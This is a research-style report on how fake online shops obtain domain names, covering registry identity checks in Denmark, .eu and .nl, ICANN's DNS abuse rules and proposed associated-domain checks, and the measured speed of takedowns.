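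In *Submission of Interisle research report*, Rose and Aaron (2026) report that their consultancy, Interisle, counted 85 million new domain names under generic endings in 2025, of which 8.5 million were on blocklists by May 2026. They think the true share of malicious names may be nearer 20 per cent than 10, because blocklists miss many and criminals leave some names unused for months. These figures cover phishing, malware and scams of all kinds. DoppelCart bought nearly all its names under .shop, where 7.4 per cent of the new names from 2025 reached a blocklist.

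A participant in an ICANN mailing list, who signs as karl (2026), called this hearsay because a blocklist entry is a third party's accusation. He accepted that such entries could point to names worth a closer look. The blocklist operators Spamhaus and SURBL helped sponsor the research, though Rose and Aaron state that sponsors had no influence on the findings.

About 88 per cent of the blocklisted names were bought in bulk, which Rose and Aaron define as at least ten names from one registrar with no more than ten minutes between purchases. In the largest batch, the Japanese registrar GMO sold 10,848 meaningless .bond names in just over five hours. Honest customers might buy ten names in an afternoon, but few would need thousands of random strings. A registrar could stop such an order because of its size, without knowing who the buyer was.

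Registrars have some reason not to vet buyers. Registries and registrars often sell the first year cheaply and hope to earn money from renewals. Criminals rarely renew, but they keep buying new names, and checks that annoy honest customers may cost a registrar more than the abuse does. Rose and Aaron also infer that many criminals pay with real money rather than stolen cards, because many disputed card payments would have forced registrars to change their practices. If so, screening for stolen cards will miss these buyers.

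A domain ending can grow quickly without this much abuse. The .xyz ending nearly doubled in size in 2025, and only 3.8 per cent of its new names ended up on a blocklist. That share differs even more between registrars, at 4.7 per cent for GoDaddy and 87.6 per cent for NiceNIC.

ICANN's contracts do not yet limit bulk purchases of domain names. GNSO's *Issue Report DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025), from the ICANN body that writes policy for generic endings, lists open API access for new customers as a gap. A few months earlier, GNSO volunteers had more cautiously called the link with abuse a "possible correlation" in the *DNS Abuse Small Team Report* (2025). The policy work was still in its "very early stages" in July 2026, according to Murphy's *ICANN rules could hamper agentic AI domain regs* (2026). The proposal would "introduce friction" for bulk buyers whom a registrar has no reason to trust,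 which Murphy points out could also hinder AI agents that buy names.

### Identity checks in Denmark and China

Denmark has the best before-and-after figures for fake shops. In November 2017, an analysis for DIFO, the organisation behind the .dk registry, found 3,075 probable scam shops, or 6.73 per cent of active .dk web shops. The registry then tightened its identity checks. By the end of March 2018, the number had fallen to 475, or 1.03 per cent, according to DIFO's *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone*. Both percentages imply a total of about 46,000 shops, so a shrinking market does not explain the decline.

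DIFO had an interest in a good result, and the analysis had no comparison group. The analysis looked for domains suspected of infringing intellectual property, so it would miss a fake shop that sold generic goods under an invented brand. Still, a fall of 2,600 shops in so short a time is hard to explain without the new checks.

The improvement seems to have lasted. The registry, now called Punktum dk, had about 1.3 million names in 2025 and contacted 953 holders about suspected or confirmed abuse, according to its *dk a secure domain*. It suspended only 12 names after complaints, which could reflect little abuse or a reluctance to act. Court orders are a more independent measure. Danish internet providers were blocking 3,578 domains by court order, mostly over intellectual property and gambling, and only seven ended in .dk.

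Danish residents prove their identity with MitID, the national electronic ID. For buyers abroad, software first assesses the risk. Those it flags have 25 days to send documents, which for private individuals are photo ID, proof of address and a selfie, as Punktum dk's *Data and ID verification of registrants* explains. A new foreign buyer cannot use the name until the required checks are complete, under Punktum dk's *Procedure for checking contact information and identity of a new registrant* (2026). Checking before use matters because ICANN lets registrars confirm contact details up to 15 days after the sale, while the cheapest shop in the earlier example breaks even in about eight hours.

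China's domain ending, .cn, also requires proof of identity, yet ICANN describes it as among the most abused. ICANN suggests that the quality of the checks and the wider context explain the contrast with .dk, but it offers no data on either. The Danish system ties a resident to state records through a secure login, which is harder to fake than a copied document. Criminals may also pay people to lend their real identities, so that the check confirms a real person but doesn't reveal who runs the shop. And because .cn has far more registered names than .dk, it could have many more abusive ones even at the same rate of abuse.

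Stricter rules once drove criminals away from .cn. Nosyk and colleagues cite research from 2011 showing that spammers switched to other domain endings after the registry demanded more from buyers and raised the minimum price from about 15 cents to $10. Because the price and the rules changed together, it is hard to know which mattered more.

### How the .eu registry scores its buyers

EURid, the registry for .eu, looks for suspicious domain purchases and questions only those buyers. Its list of abuses includes selling counterfeits and taking money for goods that never arrive (Desmet and Van Wesemael, 2019, *Detecting and preventing domain name abuse in .eu*). The list therefore covers fake shops that ICANN's definition of DNS abuse leaves out.

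EURid's general manager describes the procedure in *eu, .ευ & .ею and DNS Abuse* (Janssen, 2023). When somebody registers a name, software examines the buyer's name, address and email, the registrar, how random the domain name looks, and the name servers that will direct visitors to the site. One model looks for similarities with earlier malicious registrations, and another uses reputation. If the software predicts abuse, EURid holds back the technical entry that makes the name work and asks the buyer to confirm the registration details. EURid retrains the models every day on blocklists and past registrations, and they also learn from human reviewers' decisions, according to its *Abuse Prevention and Early Warning System*.

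Janssen reports that the system found more than 80 per cent of malicious names, and that more than 80 per cent of the names it flagged were malicious. EURid measured this before the system began delaying names, when it only made predictions. Once a registry delays a name, the buyer may never get to misuse it, so it is difficult to know whether the prediction was right. EURid has also reported that outside evidence of abuse confirmed a lower share of the flags, 75 per cent.

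At the same error rates, a screening system would flag more good names for each bad one it caught where bad names are rare. The Dutch ending .nl had about 2,580 new registrations a day, of which only three appeared in Netcraft's abuse reports within 30 days, according to SIDN Labs' *Malicious registrations rapid test* (2022). Suppose a system catches 80 per cent of bad names and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones. Under .nl, it would flag two or three bad names a day and about 26 good ones. Rose and Aaron's figures for .shop imply about 670 bad names among 9,000 new ones a day, so the same system would flag more than 530 bad names and 84 good ones. The figures come from different blocklists and periods, but the gap is so wide that screening under .shop would clearly inconvenience fewer honest buyers for each criminal it stopped.

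Automatically generated buyer details could make this kind of scoring less accurate. In an earlier study of .eu that Nosyk and colleagues cite, 20 campaigns accounted for 80 per cent of malicious registrations, and some buyers gave streets that did not exist in the country they named. A language model can invent a different, plausible buyer for every purchase, and operators can spread their purchases over several days to hide a batch. Varying the registrar and the name servers would take them more effort than changing the name on a form.

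### What EU law requires

NIS2, a European cybersecurity directive from 2022, makes some of this vetting a legal duty. Article 28 requires registries and companies that sell domain names to keep accurate and complete data on the holder of each name, including an email address and a phone number. They must also have and publish procedures for verifying the data, and answer justified requests for it within 72 hours.

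The article does not require an identity document. Nosyk and colleagues read the directive as requiring a check of at least one contact detail. A fake-shop operator may be able to pass that check by clicking a link in an email. Accurate data would still help investigators connect a buyer's shops afterwards.

EU member states had until October 2024 to write the NIS2 directive into national law. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they had not fully done so. Practice in 2026 still depends on the country and the registry. Denmark has gone well beyond an email check, and its registry, Punktum dk, now bases its identity checks partly on the country's NIS2 law. The DNS Research Federation found that most registries for EU national endings acted as problems arose, while a minority were experimenting with automated identity checks. These endings had 15 per cent of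 the world market but only 3 per cent of malicious use. Low abuse was associated with efforts to keep data accurate, though other differences between the endings may also explain it.

### The registrars' objections

A registrar that sells a name for $2 cannot afford to have an employee check the buyer's passport. Checking only risky buyers keeps this cost down, and a registry can do the checks for all its registrars. The registry Punktum dk does this by default and charges nothing for it, according to OpusDNS's *dk*. Rose and Aaron add that cheap, unchecked names also have a cost, which fraud victims bear instead of the seller.

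Identity checks also create new stores of personal data. CircleID's *Alternative Insights on Article 28 of the NIS2 Directive* (2024) defends Article 28 by pointing out that EU privacy law requires a balance between data protection and other rights. Registries can also limit what they keep. Punktum dk checks a Danish buyer's personal number against the official register and then discards the number, which the registrar never sees. This is less reassuring for a foreign buyer who has to send a photo ID and a selfie.

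Vetting may also delay honest buyers. Janssen says that after a false alarm at .eu, the buyer needs only a little extra effort to confirm the registration details. The Danish procedure can be harder for foreigners, because Punktum dk accepts documents only in Danish or English and has to approve them. A Portuguese shopkeeper might need a translation before opening a shop under a .dk name.

Before the Danish reform, fraudsters registered domain names under stolen identities, and DIFO asked people to report letters about names they had never registered. A MitID login makes this harder than a form that accepts any name and address. Checks on foreign documents are weaker, since AI tools can help forge both the papers and the selfie. But forgery takes time and may fail, so these checks are still a bigger obstacle than an unchecked form, especially for somebody who needs thousands of domain names.

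The strongest objection to vetting buyers is that criminals will buy elsewhere. FUNNULL, a company that supplies infrastructure to online fraudsters, split the names 00044.pink to 00099.pink among three registrars on a single day in September 2024, so each registrar saw only part of the batch. Rose and Aaron found that FUNNULL kept buying names from American registrars after the United States sanctioned it in May 2025.

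While Denmark was cleaning up, shoppers in Germany could still encounter fake shops. In Verbraucherzentrale's *Fake-Shops* (2018), German consumer organisations reported more than a million page addresses that led to such shops, mostly on domains that their previous owners had given up. Many ended in .de, whose registry did not check identities. When a cycling club complained about shops at two of its old addresses, the registry replied that it was not responsible for the content of websites, even though the new owner had registered with streets that did not exist. The organisations had no earlier count, so nobody can tell whether any of these shops had moved from Denmark.

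A common rule for all generic domain endings would give buyers fewer ways to avoid checks. DoppelCart's operators, for example, could not have escaped the checks at .shop by switching to another cheap generic ending. Nosyk and colleagues expect that some criminals would then steal identities or break into legitimate websites, which doesn't require buying a domain.

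## What must a registrar do once a domain is reported, and should it check the buyer's other domains?

Some fraudsters will pass any check made when they buy a domain, so registrars also have to deal with shops that are already open. Since April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars to act when they have good evidence of phishing or a few other harms. But a registrar that suspends a fake shop does not have to check the same customer's other domains, so any fake shops on them can stay open until somebody reports each one. ICANN's policy body, the GNSO, is drafting a rule that would require registrars to check those domains.

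### Which fake shops count as DNS abuse

The contracts define DNS abuse as malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to a fraudulent site) and spam that helps deliver any of these. A registrar must act promptly once it has "actionable evidence", meaning enough information to reasonably conclude that somebody is using the domain for one of these harms. The rules set no deadline in hours or days. According to GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026), "promptly" means without unreasonable delay, and how long that is depends on the case.

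A clone that harvests card details, as DoppelCart's did, is phishing, so its registrar has to act. Fraud as such and counterfeit sales are not on the list. If a shop takes payment and sends nothing, the registrar may suspend it under its own terms of service, but ICANN has no grounds to punish a registrar that does nothing. BogusBazaar's shops often combined phishing with this kind of fraud, stealing card details and then charging the shopper as well.

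A screenshot of a storefront in an abuse report does not prove phishing, but a recording of the checkout form sending a test card number to an unknown server comes close. Registrars complain that they receive many incomplete reports they cannot use, according to *ICANN85 abuse policy discussions expected to move at light speed* by CENTR, the association of Europe's national registries. If criminals hack a real shop and add a card-stealing form, suspending its domain also closes the honest owner's business, so it may be better to alert the owner or the host.

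A registrar can have little recorded DNS abuse and still sell names to fake shops. *Detecting Malicious Domain Registration Batches*, an earlier study by ICANN researchers Cheadle, Gañán and colleagues, describes a registrar that sold more than half of its new names in batches, though blocklists contained fewer than 1 per cent of them. The researchers looked at some of the sites and found many Chinese-language stores that stayed online only briefly. They thought these might be fake shops, which their blocklists did not cover.

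### Why registrars avoid judging shops

Christian Dawson runs the i2Coalition, a trade association for domain and internet infrastructure companies. In CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse*, he points out that a registrar can suspend, delete or lock a whole domain but cannot remove a single page. He therefore thinks the host or the police should deal with harmful content on a legitimate website. ICANN may not make policy on content, a restriction Dawson considers important for keeping the internet neutral.

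This argument is strong for a marketplace with one dishonest seller, because suspending the domain would punish everyone else on the site. It is weaker for a domain bought only to run a fake shop, because suspension would remove no innocent content. The harder problem with such a domain is proving the fraud, since a registrar can test a card form but can't see whether a parcel arrives.

Andrew Campling, a consultant, wants the ICANN community to reconsider whether its definition of DNS abuse should cover fraud and scams. In CircleID's *DNS Abuse and Criminal Infrastructure*, he says ICANN should not become a global content regulator and national law should define what is illegal. Under his proposal, registrars would check risky customers more closely and act earlier on credible evidence. Some registries for national and regional domain endings, such as EURid, already use a wider definition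 than ICANN. But to judge fraud cases, a registrar would need evidence from shoppers, banks or payment firms, who have little reason to send it today.

### ICANN's first termination for DNS abuse

Registrars need ICANN accreditation to sell generic domains, and ICANN can withdraw it. ICANN first did so over DNS abuse in August 2026, more than two years after the duty took effect. The registrar was Trustname, an Estonian-registered company accredited in 2023 that advertised itself as "bulletproof". Its stated policy was to give customers the benefit of the doubt, and even customers who seriously broke its rules could move their domains to another registrar instead of losing them.

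ICANN's breach notices described domains at the registrar Trustname that impersonated banks and a government tax agency. Trustname left them up for weeks and acted only after ICANN intervened, according to *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) by NetBeacon, an institute that measures DNS abuse and passes on reports of it. ICANN sent four notices within 78 days. On 27 August, it decided to end Trustname's accreditation from 11 September, because Trustname had missed a deadline to fix a breach and because it had committed four breaches in a year, when three are enough for termination.

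Trustname could therefore keep selling domains for at least three months after the first notice, while the cheapest shop in the earlier example needs about eight hours to break even. A termination also doesn't close any shops by itself, because ICANN moves the existing domains to another registrar at no cost to their owners. The new registrar then has to deal with the bad ones.

NetBeacon believes that enforcement is changing how registrars behave, though two earlier cases suggest that a warning did not drive criminal customers away. ICANN sent breach notices to the registrars Aceville in September 2024 and Ultahost in February 2025. Rose and Aaron found that 83 per cent of the names Aceville sold in 2025, and 57 per cent of Ultahost's, had reached a blocklist by the end of April 2026. Blocklists cover more than DNS abuse, so these figures are not counts of broken contracts. In October 2026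 ICANN reported another case against a registrar that had been too slow to stop abuse, according to *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen* in Domain Brief, a German newsletter on the domain industry.

ICANN also publishes data on the complaints it receives about registrars and registries, most recently for August 2025 to July 2026. The data separate allegations from complaints that ICANN's staff found actionable, and domains bought for abuse from hacked ones. CircleID's *ICANN’s New Data Sharpens the Picture of DNS-abuse Enforcement* explains that a rise in allegations may only mean that more people complain. The share of allegations that prove actionable would be a better test of enforcement, but CircleID did not report it.

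### How an associated domain check would work

Under the GNSO proposal, a registrar with actionable evidence of DNS abuse on one domain would have to carry out an associated domain check. The evidence could come from an outside report or the registrar's own monitoring. It could concern abuse that has already stopped, so an operator could not avoid the check by taking the page down. A prediction or an unsupported accusation would not be enough, and abuse on a hacked domain would not trigger a check.

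If somebody proves that a cloned shoe shop is stealing card numbers, the registrar would look for other domains in the same account or under the same holder's name. It could also look for similar names, shared name servers and patterns that outside reports describe. It would have to use information reasonably available in its normal business, but would not have to collect new data or ask other registrars. A registrar that sells through resellers could leave the search to them, but would remain responsible for the result.

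The registrar would look for evidence of DNS abuse on each domain it found. The existing duty to act would apply only where it had that evidence, and a connection to the shoe shop would not be enough. The registrar would also have to be able to show ICANN when it ran the check, what it reviewed, how many domains it found and what it did about them. As with the existing duty, the only deadline is "promptly".

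The proposal has some gaps when applied to fake shops. The draft requires registrars to find out whether associated domains "are used for DNS Abuse", so it is unclear what they must do about domains a customer has bought but not yet used. A cautious registrar might wait until those shops open. A customer whose shops take real payments and deliver nothing would never trigger a check, however many shops he ran. And because each registrar would search only its own customers, an operator could limit how many domains each check could find by buying from several registrars, as FUNNULL did with its .pink names.

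### What ICANN's researchers found with public data

In October 2026 ICANN published OCTO-044, a study of how many related domains an outsider can find without customer records. The researchers started with newly registered generic domains that were added to blocklists between 24 and 30 September 2025, about 4,000 a day. They then searched for related domains in three ways, which OSIR's *ICANN* (2026) describes. OSIR is a registrar that sells automated access to domain names, so it has a stake in how ICANN treats bulk buyers.

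| What two domains had in common | Reported domains with a match |
|---|---|
| Same registrar and name servers, created within seconds | 16.1% |
| Same registrar and name servers, created within hours | 32.6% |
| Same IP address and name servers, first in use within hours | 17.6% |
| Any of these | 56.4% |

Unrelated customers often share a registrar and name servers, so the researchers also used a statistical model to keep only groups of domains with similar names. Their slides, ICANN's *Associated Domain Discovery*, give the examples "parcels1", "parcels2" and "parcels3".

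The method could have found only 4.6 per cent of the reported domains before a blocklist listed them, according to CircleID's *ICANN Study Links 56% of Malicious Domains to Related Registrations*. This was partly because many registries sent ICANN their data only once a week. The researchers estimated that the share would have been 10 per cent with data no more than 30 minutes old. The method can look for related domains only after one of them is on a blocklist, and by then the others may be about to be listed too.

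The search also found domains that no blocklist had listed, an average of 2.32 for each reported domain under the strictest method. Many came from a single campaign, according to Domain Brief's *Mehr als die Hälfte der gemeldeten Missbrauchsdomains ist mit anderen Domains verbunden*. The campaign's operators used software to generate six-character names under one domain ending, in bursts that sometimes exceeded 6,000 domains. Without that campaign, the average falls from 2.53 to 1.54 for domains reported by commercial blocklists, and from 4.39 to 0.99 for those reported by free ones. Nobody has confirmed that all the extra domains were malicious.

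This method may also work less well for fake shops than for other kinds of abuse. DoppelCart copied more than 44,000 brands. If its domain names resembled those brands, they would have differed from each other, and the filter might have discarded the connection between them. AI can also easily invent thousands of unrelated shop names.

### What registrars can see, and whom they might hurt

A registrar can link two shops with dissimilar names if its own records show the same account, payment details or IP address behind both, even if the names were bought weeks apart and point to different servers. It also doesn't have to wait for registry data. In their earlier study, Cheadle and colleagues estimated that immediate access to registration data could have exposed 23,000 of 102,000 malicious names from batches sooner. Neither study measured how much account and payment data would add.

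Rose and Aaron describe a case where a check at one registrar could have found most of a network's domains. They started from 76,892 blocklisted .loan domains and found nearly 31,800 more that matched them in registrar, timing, hosting and naming pattern. The American registrar Dynadot had sold 84,449 domains, more than three quarters of the combined total. In September 2025, none of the additional domains had been suspended. FUNNULL had apparently bought most of the domains, and its customers ran investment scams and gambling sites as well as phishing, so the proposed rule might not have covered every domain.

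Honest customers can look much the same in this data. OSIR's example is an agency that buys forty variations of a client's brand in one afternoon. Cheadle and colleagues compared their batches with one registrar's account records and found that small batches sometimes mixed unrelated customers, though batches of ten or more did not. Batches of over 1,000 also contained names with no visible connection, perhaps because resellers pass on many customers' orders at once. Similar names alone are an even weaker guide. In *ADC detection strategy*, Chiao (2026) reported that his team had sorted about 4.3 million domains into 1.25 million possible groups, many based on little more than a shared beginning and ending.

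Account data can also mislead. A web designer may keep 60 clients' shops in one account, and if one client is a fraudster, suspending the whole account would take 59 honest shops offline. The GNSO draft warns registrars about this risk with resellers and services that hide an owner's identity. It offers less help to an owner whose site goes offline by mistake. According to a transcript of a May meeting (GNSO, 2026), some members of the working group thought existing remedies might not be clear enough, while others considered remedies for suspensions outside the group's remit.

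### Who supports the checks

The working group that wrote the draft includes registrars, registries, business users, governments and civil society. It reached full consensus on eleven of the thirteen recommendations and pieces of guidance. ICANN's At-Large committee, which represents individual internet users, objected to the other two, which cover safeguards and how ICANN should later measure the policy's success.

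Registrars worry about how much work the checks would take. The industry news site Domain Incite cites 116,000 confirmed cases of abuse in data that the working group discussed. If each check took 15 minutes, they would take 29,000 hours in total, or about 16 years of work for one full-time employee. That is manageable when spread across the industry, though a large campaign would take much longer to review and some registrars would have far more cases than others. Some registrars already run these checks voluntarily. In a GNSO (2026) transcript of a March meeting, one registrar demonstrates a tool that began as customer-support software and now searches for a criminal's other domains.

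Business users want a firmer rule. The ICANN Business Constituency (2026) asked in March for mandatory checks with time limits, a narrow scope and a way for owners to object. The draft leaves out the time limits. Internet service providers support the package as it stands but prefer flexible criteria, and they want ICANN to count false positives, appeals and reinstatements. CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks* also describes comments from individuals. Fatima Cambronero argued that evidence connecting two domains should justify investigating the second but not acting against it. Karen Yousefi warned that wrongly connecting domains could disrupt legitimate sites, and Laura Ndubi asked for a way to challenge decisions.

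Other supporters think the checks do not go far enough. Alvarez and Hughes, in *Moving Beyond Associated Domain Checks*, also want ICANN to ban short-term leasing of domains. At an October 2026 meeting in Bali, ICANN's committee of governments suggested that registrars share information, which would make it harder to hide a campaign by splitting it across several of them. The committee also wants the checks in force before the new domain endings from ICANN's current application round go live. Domain Brief notes that the committee did not put this to ICANN's board as formal advice.

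The 40-day comment period on the draft ended in late September. A timeline in ICANN At-Large's *At-Large Workspace on DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP 1*, from April 2026, puts the final report in September 2027. The GNSO's council and ICANN's board would then have to approve it, and ICANN would need time to put it into effect. Until then, these checks are optional for registrars.

### The dispute over how many domains criminals buy

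How much the checks could achieve depends partly on how many domains criminals hold, and the best-known estimate is in dispute. Rose and Aaron's consultancy, Interisle, started with the 8.5 million new names from 2025 that were already on a blocklist, which were 10 per cent of that year's new names. It added the names it expected blocklists to catch by the end of 2026, for a total of about 10.1 million. It then added two unlisted names for every three in that total, a ratio it took from Cheadle and colleagues, and reached 16.8 million, or 20 per cent of all new names.

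The last step is the weakest, because Cheadle and colleagues measured the ratio for phishing, malware and botnets, while Interisle applied it to blocklisted names of every kind, including scams and spam. In Interisle's case studies, searching for associated domains added 38 to 63 per cent more names. Applied to 10.1 million names, those rates would give a total share of roughly 16 to 19 per cent. But Interisle had noticed at least two of the domain endings it studied, .loan and .pink, because they were growing unusually fast, so they may not be typical. On the other hand, Cheadle and colleagues left out batches of more than 1,000 names, and criminals often buy larger ones.

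Dawson also objects that the 10 per cent figure covers much more than DNS abuse, since it includes scam sites, sites advertised in spam and blocklist entries with no specific reason given. He adds that a blocklist entry does not prove that a registrar should suspend a domain. In a later article on CircleID, *The Question Isn’t Whether the Harm Is Real*, he argues that measuring harm does not settle who should act against it.

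Rose and Aaron replied in CircleID's *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse* that security professionals build these lists from observed abuse and the lists protect billions of people. They also think the lists miss a lot of abuse. The FBI published more than 332,000 domains it had found on FUNNULL's infrastructure, and only 56.6 per cent of them ever appeared on the blocklists Interisle monitors.

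ICANN's researchers joined the dispute in August. According to Campling on CircleID, they warned against treating every blocklisted domain as confirmed DNS abuse, and criticised Interisle for citing ICANN's methods without fully explaining where it had departed from them. Campling accepts these points but thinks the main worry remains, because criminals may still control a substantial share of new names.

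The two sides are partly measuring different things. Interisle counts domains on blocklists, which may include a fake shop that takes money and sends nothing, even though ICANN's contracts do not require the shop's registrar to act. Its figures are therefore better evidence of who buys domain names than of how often registrars break their contracts. A registrar can still investigate a blocklisted shop by opening the site and testing the checkout. If the form sends card details to criminals, the registrar has enough evidence to suspend the domain and check the customer's other domains.

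## How quickly are fake shops taken down, and does speed matter?

A shop can go offline within minutes once a registrar decides to suspend its domain. But it may already have traded for days while somebody found it, proved the fraud and got a company to act. Security firms often get a phishing page offline within an hour. Fake shops seem to last much longer, although few studies measure them separately from other sites. Faster removal may not hurt their operators much, since a network that loses only a cheap domain with each takedown can still make money if every shop lasts a day.

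### Where the hours go

A takedown begins when someone notices the shop, such as a defrauded buyer, the retailer whose site it copies, or a security company that scans new domains. Cloaking can make this stage very long, because a scanner that is shown a harmless page won't detect the shop.

Whoever finds the shop then collects evidence, such as the full web address, screenshots and a recording of what the checkout does with a test card number. Noting the country and device type also helps, because some shops show the fraudulent page only to visitors from certain places. An employee who opens the link elsewhere may see nothing wrong and close the case.

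Next, whoever finds the shop has to choose where to report it. A host can disconnect the server, but the operators can point the same domain at another one. If a registrar or registry suspends the domain, the files remain on the server and the operators can attach a new name to them. A content network such as Cloudflare can stop relaying the traffic or pass the complaint to the site's host. Someone who reports to all of them at once doesn't have to guess which will act first.

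A company that receives a report of a fake shop has to check it and may want to hear from its customer. Legal complaints can be especially slow, and Netcraft's *The 72-Hour Problem* estimates that many of them, including copyright notices, take 48 to 72 hours. Netcraft has an interest in this estimate because it sells a faster alternative, but the figure is plausible for a process that involves formal notices. A retailer could therefore wait that long even with an obvious copyright case against a clone.

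Suspending a domain takes little work. The registrar cancels it or points it to a server that doesn't show the shop. Some visitors may still reach the shop for a while, because internet providers keep temporary copies of the domain's old address record.

### Why a shop is harder to prove than a bank login

A bank can immediately confirm fraud when a page asks for its customers' passwords at an address the bank does not own. But anyone may sell shoes, so an analyst who finds an unfamiliar shoe shop has to work out whether the business exists, where the payments go and whether customers receive anything.

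Checking suspected fake shops can take a lot of work. *Counterfighting Counterfeit* (Wabeke, Moura and colleagues, 2020) describes how the registry for .nl asked the card issuer ICS to examine 1,407 shops that its software had flagged. ICS's analysts spent a week checking the shops by hand, including which payment provider each one used. Of the 1,226 shops that were still online, they confirmed 894 as fraudulent. The other 332 were false alarms, including 38 addresses that redirected to legitimate shops.

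Even when a cloned shop steals card numbers, an analyst has to get past any cloaking and go through the checkout to confirm the theft, while a fake bank login is usually recognizable from the first page.

### How long the sites stay online

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs one of the largest takedown services. Its *Active Cyber Defence The 6th Year* gives results for 2022, and *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) gives newer ones from Netcraft, the company that carries out takedowns with the NCSC. Identity Digital, a registry with many generic domain endings, published the *Anti-Abuse Report Q3 2026* (2026). The longest takedown times come from the security firm Bolster, whose data appear in the 2026 fraud report by Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites. *Scams overtake phishing as attacks grow shorter-lived* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises them.

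| Source | Sites covered | Start of the clock | Time to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, 2022 | fake shops, phishing pages and three kinds of technical attack together | not stated | median 56.29 hours |
| NCSC, 2022 | cryptocurrency investment scams | not stated | median 1 hour |
| NCSC, 2022 | harmful addresses that the public reported | not stated | within 6 hours on average |
| Netcraft with the NCSC, year to April 2026 | phishing pages | not stated | more than half within 1 hour |
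| Identity Digital, July to September 2026 | domains with any kind of abuse | receipt of the report | 70% of 8,922 temporary suspensions within 24 hours |
| Bolster, April to June 2026 | phishing campaigns | not stated | average 22 days |

The median of 56 hours is the closest figure for fake shops, but it is four years old and also covers four other kinds of attack. Phishing probably lowered it, since ITPro's *NCSC neutralizes fewer cyber crime campaigns for first time in six years* gives a median of seven hours for phishing in 2022, apparently for attacks hosted in the UK. Another kind of attack in the group must have lasted longer, but it may have been hacked servers rather than shops.

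The NCSC removed 139,522 fake-shop campaigns in 2020, with 222,353 addresses between them, according to DIGIT. The share of all attacks that it removed within 24 hours fell that year from 64.6 to 55.5 per cent. This doesn't necessarily mean that hosts became slower, because the agency had also begun to pursue more types of scam, and some of these may have taken longer to remove.

Bolster's average of 22 days can be right even if most phishing pages disappear within an hour. A campaign may use hundreds of addresses, and it lasts until the final one stops working. A few long campaigns also raise an average much more than a median. Even if half of the pages disappear within an hour, the other half could last for two hours or two months.

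Takedown times also depend on when the clock starts. Netcraft's *The Ultimate Guide to Domain Takedown Services in 2026* describes a common measure that runs from the detection or confirmation of a harmful site until it first becomes unavailable anywhere. By this measure, a shop that trades unnoticed for three weeks and disappears 40 minutes after its discovery has a takedown time of 40 minutes. Netcraft advertises a median of 33 minutes for phishing sites. Its own article *Your Phishing Takedown Program Looks Active. But Is It Protecting Anyone?* says typical domain takedowns approach 24 hours or more, and removing every copy can take even longer.

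Recorded Future found that 40 per cent of the older DoppelCart fake shops were still online in November, having survived for weeks. The phishing domain names in the INFERMAL study lasted only about an hour after they reached a blocklist, but that study left out the longest survivors.

### Two detectors in the Netherlands

In 2017, researchers at SIDN, the registry for .nl, built BrandCounter to find shops that sold counterfeit luxury goods. They had noticed that these shops put long lists of brands in their page titles to rank higher in search results. BrandCounter opened every .nl website about once a month and compared the words in its title with a list of more than 1,100 brand names and words such as "discount". It flagged sites with at least five matches.

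This simple rule flagged 18,952 shops in just over a year and a half. About 80 per cent of them used domains that previous owners, such as bakeries and beauty parlours, had let expire. One registrar, which Wabeke and colleagues call Registrar A, had sold 42 per cent of the names. It was among the cheapest and let customers register names in bulk through an API.

SIDN sent Registrar A three lists between January and May 2018. The registrar checked the customers' contact details, judged each shop separately and suspended 3,708 of the 4,107 domains. The lists shrank from 3,560 domains to 399 and then 148, which means few new shops of this type were appearing at the registrar.

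The contact details mattered because .nl's rules require them to be accurate. A registrar that found a false name or address could act without proving that a handbag was counterfeit. This approach is useful against fake shops in general, but it fails when operators use a real person's details.

BrandCounter soon found far fewer fake shops, so in early 2019 SIDN built a second detector, FaDe, which did not use the words on the page. It used nine clues about the domain and its technical setup, including whether the name had a previous owner, the hour of its registration and the buyer's email provider. Another clue was the lack of a mail server. Of 231 fraudulent shops that ICS supplied as examples, 227 had none. The researchers trained the software on most of these shops and a similar number of honest ones.

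FaDe correctly classified all 93 sites kept back for testing. It was less accurate when it screened about 30,000 real online shops under .nl to produce the list that ICS checked by hand. The 332 false alarms were only about 1 per cent of the shops it examined, but 27 per cent of the flagged shops that were still online. That share was high because fraudulent shops were rare, as in the screening of new .nl names.

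SIDN and ICS reported the 894 confirmed shops to their registrars. By 1 May, about three months later, 747 were gone, judging by changes to their pages. In most of the remaining cases, the registrar had not replied and the owner's details were genuine, so SIDN itself had no grounds to remove the domain.

Wabeke and colleagues conclude that the sellers had adapted. Of the 894 shops, 707 had no BrandCounter words in their titles, and none had more than three. The sellers now described colours and types of clothing instead of naming brands. Registrar B had replaced Registrar A as the most popular, and the shops had moved to different hosts. BrandCounter may instead have removed the sellers who listed brands and left behind others who never had. Either way, the removals did not end the trade. SIDN reported getting 4,340 fake shops taken down in 2019, using a detector that it now called 79.3 per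 cent accurate.

FaDe's clues are still relevant to AI-generated storefronts, because a shop with original text and pictures can still use a recently expired domain and lack a mail server. But an operator who knows the clues can easily remove several of them, for instance by setting up a mail server and using an ordinary email provider.

In the Dutch data, half of the shops generated about 100 requests a day to the .nl name servers in the week before SIDN reported them, while 55 busy shops averaged 1,000. These requests are not a count of shoppers, but a team that can handle only some shops quickly would probably protect more people by starting with the busy ones.

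### Replacements bought in advance

By 2026 some operators were preparing for takedowns. *Scammers rebuild fake shopping sites within hours of a takedown* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Akamai's finding that criminals buy look-alike domains in bulk and leave them unused for weeks or months. Security software treats an old domain with no complaints against it as safer than a newly bought one. Operators with a stock of these domains also don't have to buy a replacement after a takedown.

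Akamai says replacement shops can appear within hours. It gives examples of how operators do this but doesn't measure how often they succeed. In one retail scam, more than 1,200 look-alike .shop domains shared one IP address, much of their code and the design of their payment pages. If a registrar suspended one domain, the others could keep collecting card numbers.

The shared address is also a weakness, because the host could disconnect all 1,200 shops at once. A blocklist could also include the whole address, but only if no legitimate site used it. SIDN's researchers checked some of the addresses behind the .nl shops and found other counterfeit stores there, along with what seemed to be legitimate small businesses in Turkey.

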